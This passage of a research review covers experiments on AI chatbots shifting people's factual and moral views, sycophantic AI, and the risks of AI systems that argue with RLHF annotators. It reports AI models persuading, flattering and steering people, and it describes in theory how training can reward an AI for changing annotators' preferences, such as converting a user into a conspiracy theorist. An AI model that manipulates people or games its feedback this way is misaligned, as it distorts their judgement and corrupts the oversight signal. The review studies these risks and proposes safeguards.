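| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.6 |

In the first two versions, people's views moved toward whichever side the AI argued, and whether the theory was true made almost no difference. Requiring the AI to make accurate claims reduced the persuasive effect of its arguments for the theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed the effect of its arguments against them, because about nine in ten of the theories were false.

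This remedy helps much less with values. An AI that makes only accurate claims could still build equally good cases that an assistant should tell a dying patient everything and that it should leave some things out.

### Moral views and priorities

When someone changes their mind about a policy, their beliefs about the facts may have changed, or their values, or both. A man who learns that a basic income would cost more than he thought can turn against it without caring less about poverty. Since AI persuasion relies heavily on information, much of the change in the political experiments may be in beliefs about facts rather than in values. Researchers have also studied questions that are harder to settle with facts.

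In *The AI's Poker Face*, a study of 616 people, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold the position "too far" with some people and "not far enough" with others, and gave it no position with the rest. A comparison group recorded their views without talking to an AI. People moved towards whichever position the AI held, and moved further when that was "not far enough". Those whose AI had no assigned position also moved towards "not far enough", so a model without instructions is not necessarily a neutral interviewer.

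Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found something similar even though they had told the models not to advocate anything. Their 200 participants gave advice on other people's dilemmas, some after discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and the others after reading a fixed list of considerations written by AI. A questionnaire then measured their priorities. People who talked to any of the three models put more weight on personal goals, especially success and status, relative to their ties to others (by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI, so values recorded straight after the conversation would have reflected a temporary shift.

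The effects of stronger arguments can last longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from what would do the most good overall. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions, and each group moved towards its own model's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they judged by rules and by 0.98 in how far they judged by results. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

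Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. But people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment found that the effect extended to opinions about public policies, which memory alone would not explain. The principles each person encountered were chosen at random, so even if people did internalise them, the conversations manufactured the resulting preferences, which may still be sincere and lasting.

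*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports even larger effects among 53 people. Short conversations made their moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the chatbot's instructions, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. The size of these effects is uncertain because the sample was so small. People's views on how much punishment the acts deserved also stayed the same, which is odd if their underlying values had changed.

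### DeliberationBench

If an AI can move people's views in either direction, developers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls. The paper argues that people who disagree about policy may still accept balanced deliberation as a legitimate way to change minds. An AI that changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll does would then have some claim to be a good influence.

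The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine were about US politics, including taxes, voting and energy, and 36 were about how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 people online and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About a quarter of the participants were a control group who talked with the AI about travel, and the rest discussed their assigned topic with it. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

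The researchers encouraged people to explore their own views and treat the AI as a discussion partner, and did not tell the models to persuade anyone. After conversations of about ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed a topic said their views had changed.

The main result is that average support for a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This held for both the political proposals (*p* = .02) and those about chatbots (*p* = .01), and within groups defined by party or initial opinion. The researchers found no such association among people who talked about travel. However, that group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and the comparison is weaker.

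Two other results differed from those in the polls. The spread of opinion (standard deviation) rose by about 0.1 points on the 10-point scale after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = .07), so answering twice may account for some of it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the AI conversations (+0.03).

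An invented example shows how the average can match a poll when the change underneath is quite different. Suppose half the participants support a proposal and half oppose it:

| Average rating | Before | After a poll | After an AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 8 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Opponents | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap between the sides | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The poll and the AI conversations both raise the overall average by one point. In the poll, opponents found some merit in the proposal, while in the AI conversations, most of the change comes from supporters growing more enthusiastic. A benchmark that compares only average shifts would treat the two results as equal.

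The averages could also match because the experts who brief a deliberative poll and the texts that developers use to train a model favour the same proposals. People would then move in the same direction whether they had weighed the arguments or merely deferred to whoever presented them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the process may differ even when the direction matches, and advise developers against training models to score well on the benchmark.

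Their figures for individual movement also need to be compared with the control group's. After people discussed a topic with the AI, their ratings had moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so ordinary wavering adds to them instead of cancelling out. If a woman is equally likely to answer 5 or 7 each time, her two answers will match half the time and differ by 2 points the other half, so she moves 1 point on average although nothing has changed her mind. Only movement beyond the control group's can count as an effect of the discussion. Hewitt and colleagues do find that people who discussed the proposals moved significantly more than the control group, who talked about travel, but 0.94 and 1.30 overstate the discussion's effect.

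The six models had very similar effects, even though people rated DeepSeek's conversations highly and GPT-5's much lower. How much people enjoy a conversation is evidently a poor guide to how much it influences them.

### When the AI agrees

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that opinions spread out because the models told people what they wanted to hear, a fault called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People approve less of an AI that challenges them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an AI designed to be objective 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

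The best evidence that sycophancy can distort judgement comes from a study of personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and thought its answers were better.

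Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this design lacks a group that used no AI. The gap could therefore come from one AI reassuring people, from the other making them doubt themselves, or from both. In their own experiment, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. It gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet AI users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people with opposite leanings who had not used the AI. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the AI users to end up further apart.

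Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the AI and discounted its flattery. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it no longer brought people closer together, but it did not drive them apart either. The results may differ from those of the study of quarrels because an AI can explain how an investment works, but it gets only one side of a quarrel and has few facts to check that side against.

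Politics may fall in between. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on four political topics with 3,285 people. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models did not change attitudes in that study, but models the researchers had made more sycophantic or more critical sometimes did.

Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic doesn't seem to reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about their own conflicts. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they were in the right.

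An AI interviewer that praises people's answers is therefore not neutral, even if it accepts every answer. If it tells the woman that her commitment to the whole truth is admirable, it has argued for her first answer. It would be safer for the AI to say only that it has recorded her answer. A researcher could also have the AI agree warmly with a randomly chosen group, to see how many people become surer of an answer that nobody has challenged.

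### How an AI differs from a human questioner

An AI doesn't tire of arguing and is unlikely to run out of arguments. If the woman answers its first five objections and gives way to the sixth, her final answer may reflect her stamina more than her values. The researcher should fix the number of challenges in advance and use the same number for both sides.

An AI can also aim its arguments at the reasons a person has just given, as it did in the conversations about conspiracy theories. This makes a challenge more relevant, but no two people hear the same one, so researchers have to compare whole sets of transcripts to judge whether the arguments on each side were equally good.

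Measuring a steering gap precisely requires interviewing thousands of people, more than most teams of interviewers could manage. An AI can talk to all of them, argue for a randomly assigned side in each conversation, and leave an exact record of what it said.

But when one model questions many people, its slant affects all their answers. Suppose that human interviewers' own views typically push answers about 5 points in one direction or the other. If 100 interviewers each question the same number of people and their slants are independent, the slants mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 5/√100, or 0.5 points. If one model with a 5-point slant questions everyone, the error stays at 5 points, even with a million people.

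Whoever runs a model can also change its slant quickly. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Using several companies' models would guard against one company's interference, but not against a slant they share. The six models in DeliberationBench shifted opinions in much the same way, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal goals. Researchers could detect a shared slant by randomly assigning some participants to human interviewers who hold different views and comparing the answers.

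## Gathering human feedback for AI through argument

In most of those experiments, researchers had an AI talk with people to measure its influence on them. Some developers instead have AI question people to find out how an AI system should behave. Their systems push less hard than the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, but they replace a person's quick first label with a longer exchange, which may change that person's views.

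### Questions written by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for others to judge, choosing each question or case based on the person's earlier answers. Afterwards, people judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from the transcript.

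The study had 388 participants, or 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. In most comparisons, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments better after interviewing them than after reading a paragraph they had written about what they wanted. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Like the woman who said "always the whole truth", this person had stated a rule too hastily, and a question about a particular case could have exposed the mistake.

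Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share among people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no effect. This is some evidence that GPT-4 did not push everyone the same way. But GPT-4 asked different people different questions, and if some questions made people more lenient about stolen bread and others made them stricter, those effects could cancel out in the totals. The groups were also small. With 25 people in one and 75 in the other, the shares saying yes to any one question could differ by about 23 percentage points by chance alone.

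Later work has tried to train models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The researchers started with full descriptions of people's tastes in films, removed one detail at a time, and had a model write the question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model to ask such questions in the opposite order, from general ones about genres to specific ones about directors. After up to ten questions, the profile the trained model had built overlapped with the original with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.40 before training.

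However, the users in this study were also AI models, each with a fixed profile. Nothing said in a conversation could change that profile, so the study could not have detected steering. The simulated users also reported no preference whenever their profile didn't cover a question, while many real people would have made up an answer.

### Talking through what respect means

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns a separate reward model for each person through conversation. It works like this:

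1. The person names a value, such as respect, and comments on a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour the person is relying on, and suggests others they could consider.
3. The person explains why each feature does or doesn't matter, and can go back and revise their earlier comments.
4. The model finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the person to judge it.
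5. The model then uses the whole conversation to judge further examples on the person's behalf.

In one study, 21 people decided whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided what a driverless car should do when someone was bound to be harmed. The system predicted 68% of judgements about respect and 65% of those about the car. A version that used people's comments on the examples, but not the reflective dialogue, managed 59% and 53%. (The figures for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour.)

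These gains are hard to interpret because people gave the test judgements only after the dialogue. Suppose the model suggests that a respectful agent would clear up rubbish before picking apples, and the person adopts the idea. A model given the conversation will then predict the person's later judgements better than one without it, even though the idea wasn't originally the person's. Interviews suggest that this sometimes happened. Blair and colleagues name five participants in the first study who reconsidered their definition of respect after seeing the system's alternatives.

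The researchers regard such changes as refinement, and they may be right, but they did not test for steering. They could have done so by asking people to judge some of the cases before the dialogue and having the model suggest different features to randomly chosen groups.

### Interviews that build a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how GPT-4 interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about their values. Each participant picked a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about having an abortion, and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, or when the participant had lived by it. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card",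 which the participant could edit, listing what they pay attention to in such choices.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. It gives a value more weight when arrows reach it from other well-supported values.

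Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. These figures show that people were satisfied, but people in the choice blindness experiments were also content to defend answers they had not given. The interview is also slanted, because it treats a rule or slogan as a sign of some deeper value, following Taylor's idea that values are standards for judging what is worth choosing. Someone who values the rule itself will find it hard to get that onto a card.

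The stories are the bigger worry, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that this needs more study. Researchers could check for this by giving a random half of participants a story in which the character makes the opposite change. If most participants in each half think the character became wiser, the arrow reflects GPT-4's writing.

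### Critiques and other prompts for annotators

Developers have also trained models to critique an AI's answer, and annotators read the critique before judging the answer. If the critique points out a bug or a false statement, the annotator can check it. But on a question of values, a critique of only one answer amounts to a one-sided argument. A developer could test whether critiques steer annotators' judgments by showing half of them a critique of one answer and the other half an equally good critique of the competing answer.

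An experiment that showed annotators numbers instead of critiques suggests that even an unobtrusive display can affect their choices. RLHF assumes a rule by which people turn what they want into choices, and it infers the wrong preferences if they follow a different rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to make annotators follow the assumed rule.

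Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of routes. One rule for choosing between them favours the route that has scored more points so far, and the other favours the route with fewer bad decisions, even if its good decisions haven't earned points yet. Showing people each route's score under either rule moved their choices towards that rule, although nobody told them to use the score. Each group had about 40 people.

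Rewording the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the rule about points, with nine people in each group. A question about better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game that involved more luck, a reworded question moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers had not meant it to favour.

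Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is plausible in a game where the researchers taught everyone the scoring beforehand. But the woman has no such scoring system for honesty and kindness, so if a number or a critique on the screen changes her answer, a developer can't tell from the answer whether she has expressed the same view better or adopted a new one.

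### Annotators who don't object

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the choice blindness trick on RLHF annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify their choice. The workers did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

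This shows that people failed to object, which is different from failing to notice or changing their minds. AI raters, whose work Wu checked, sorted the justifications by what they described:

| What the person wrote about | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

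Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected answer. Nine people who had not objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the original choices may also have been close calls, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

The trick also came after people had chosen, so their real choices were already recorded. Ordinary annotation platforms often keep both answers on the screen and don't ask for a justification, so the finding is more relevant to systems that converse with annotators and may misstate their choices.

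Using AI judges instead of people does not solve the problem. Wu had 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, choose between answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always rejected this false claim, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons to reject it. When the models had given only a choice, without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

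Open pressure worked far better. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and it should reconsider, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. Newer models may be firmer, but developers should not assume so without testing them.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then simulated the effect of wrong labels on training, using a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons rather than labels from the experiment's annotators. Wu flipped a random share of the labels and trained two reward models of different sizes. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Yet flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy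 would hardly have noticed.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. A reward model of this kind sets the gap between two scores to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A, the gap is

ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2

If a random 20% of the labels are flipped, the share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the gap becomes

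ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05

The gap has more than halved, but A is still ahead. However, weaker scores make the reward models less useful for choosing answers. When Wu used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%.

An argument for one side can do more damage than random flips because it pushes labels in one direction. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer A. Flipping 20 labels at random leaves about 62 for A, so the reward model still learns that A is better. If an AI argues for B and wins over 30% of A's supporters, only 21 labels change, but that leaves 49 for A, so the reward model learns that B is better. Close comparisons are especially vulnerable. Flipping 30% of the labels did much more damage when Wu picked the comparisons with the smallest gaps, and people probably give way most easily on those.

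### Changing people instead of learning about them

A system that argues with annotators can look as though it is learning about them when it is only persuading them. Suppose it predicts the judgements of 100 people and gets 60 right. It argues with the other 40, and 20 of them give way. Its predictions now match 80% of people's answers, although it has learned nothing. Compare it with a system that asks good questions and really does come to predict 80 people's original answers:

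| | Agreement with first answers | Agreement with final answers |
|---|---|---|
| System that persuades | 60% | 80% |
| System that learns | 80% | 80% |

A developer who looks only at the final answers will think the two systems equally good. The 20 people who changed their answers may have seen a mistake and corrected it, but the persuasive system never argued with the 60 people who agreed with it. If it had, and half of them had changed their answers too, only 50 people (30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40) would have ended up agreeing with its predictions.

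If developers train a system to maximise agreement with final answers, training will favour whatever raises agreement, and persuading people may be easier than predicting their answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Standard methods assume that a person evaluates an AI's actions by a fixed reward function, *R*. The paper replaces this with *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind, which the AI can change. The designer then has to decide which state of mind to use when evaluating the AI's actions.

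In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob rates this at −100, but once converted he rates each further step of conspiracy content at +100. If the AI is trained to maximise the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, three steps of influence add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI is rewarded for converting him. If only Bob's final state of mind counts, converting him is rewarded after fewer steps, because his original objection is no longer included. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this last case. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

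Counting only the first state of mind is not a complete solution either. It can lock in a view that the person had good reason to outgrow. It can even reward an AI for changing people, as when a man longs to be a poet and his AI pushes him into a life he comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI may end up doing nothing. Their examples are invented, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. But they show that choosing between first and second answers is partly a moral decision, which developers can't leave to a training method.

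### A procedure for argued feedback

A developer who still wants to challenge annotators can reduce these risks at each step.

1. Get consent. Annotators should know that an AI will challenge some of their answers, that it may argue for a side it was assigned, and that they can stop without losing pay. Everyone should get the same explanation, because some people change their judgements when they know that these will train an AI, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note.
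2. Store the first answer before any argument, along with the person's confidence and an option to give no opinion. The arguing model should not be able to edit this record, and it should quote the person's exact words.
3. Leave a random share of people unchallenged, perhaps a quarter, and ask them again later. This group serves as the plain re-ask, and its answers provide a test set that no argument has touched.
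4. Decide who argues, and for which side. The model in training should not argue for its own answers. A different model should argue for a randomly assigned side, including with people who already agree. One-sided arguments are needed to measure the steering gap, but they are less fair to the annotator, so a developer could use them in a small trial and present both sides when collecting answers for training.
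5. Reward nobody for agreement. Annotators should earn the same whether or not they change their answer, and the developer should score the system on stored first answers and on the unchallenged group. The persuasive system in the example would then score 60% on the first answers.
6. Let people keep a conflict instead of making them resolve it, and fix the number of challenges in advance.
7. Ask again after a week or two, then show people the side they didn't hear and ask which answer they stand by.
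8. Choose which answer to train on.

For the last step, the developer should use the second answer only if the challenge corrected a mistake, or if the trial found a small steering gap and the person stands by the second answer after hearing both sides. Otherwise, the developer should use the first. A more cautious policy, similar to one of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, is to train only on comparisons where the two answers agree. This protects people from unwanted influence, but it discards many of the hard cases that made argument seem worthwhile.

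People who remain torn need not be forced onto one side. The usual training method gives each comparison a label μ, which is 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if they prefer B and 0.5 if they have no preference. Training then minimises

−[μ ln *P* + (1 − μ) ln(1 − *P*)]

where *P* is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers A. For a single comparison, this is lowest when *P* equals μ, so a label of 0.5 teaches the model to favour neither answer. The developer should also record why the label is 0.5. An annotator who is torn over what to tell a dying patient is not indifferent, and an AI that treats the two answers as interchangeable has missed something she cares about.

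### When to keep the first answer

For most feedback, this procedure is not worth the time. Arguing for five minutes over each comparison in the dataset Wu used would take more than 13,000 hours. Few people have a considered view about which of two friendly greetings is better, and the choice matters little. If their answers are partly random, collecting more of them takes less work than arguing, and random errors are less likely than one-sided persuasion to make the worse answer rank higher.

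Plain judgements can also be more informative than conversation. In Blair and colleagues' study of driverless cars, a simple model trained on 30 of a person's judgements predicted 79% of their other judgements, compared with 65% for the dialogue system. The dialogue took about 18 minutes on average, while judging all 50 dilemmas took about 12. For respect, the dialogue system did better, predicting 68% compared with 59% for the simple model. People disagreed more about respect, and they often combined several features in complicated ways, which may be hard to learn from a few judgements.

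Firm views are another reason to stop at the first answer. If a nurse who has worked with dying patients for twenty years gives the same confident answer twice, an argument probably won't change it. If a chatbot keeps arguing until she gives in, her new answer is more doubtful than her original one. It would be better to check that she has understood the question, correct any mistake, and then accept her answer.

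The woman, by contrast, gave "always the whole truth" as a general rule, apparently without thinking of dying patients, and an AI trained on it might apply it to thousands of them. It is worth at least asking her about the patient, as long as her first answer is kept.
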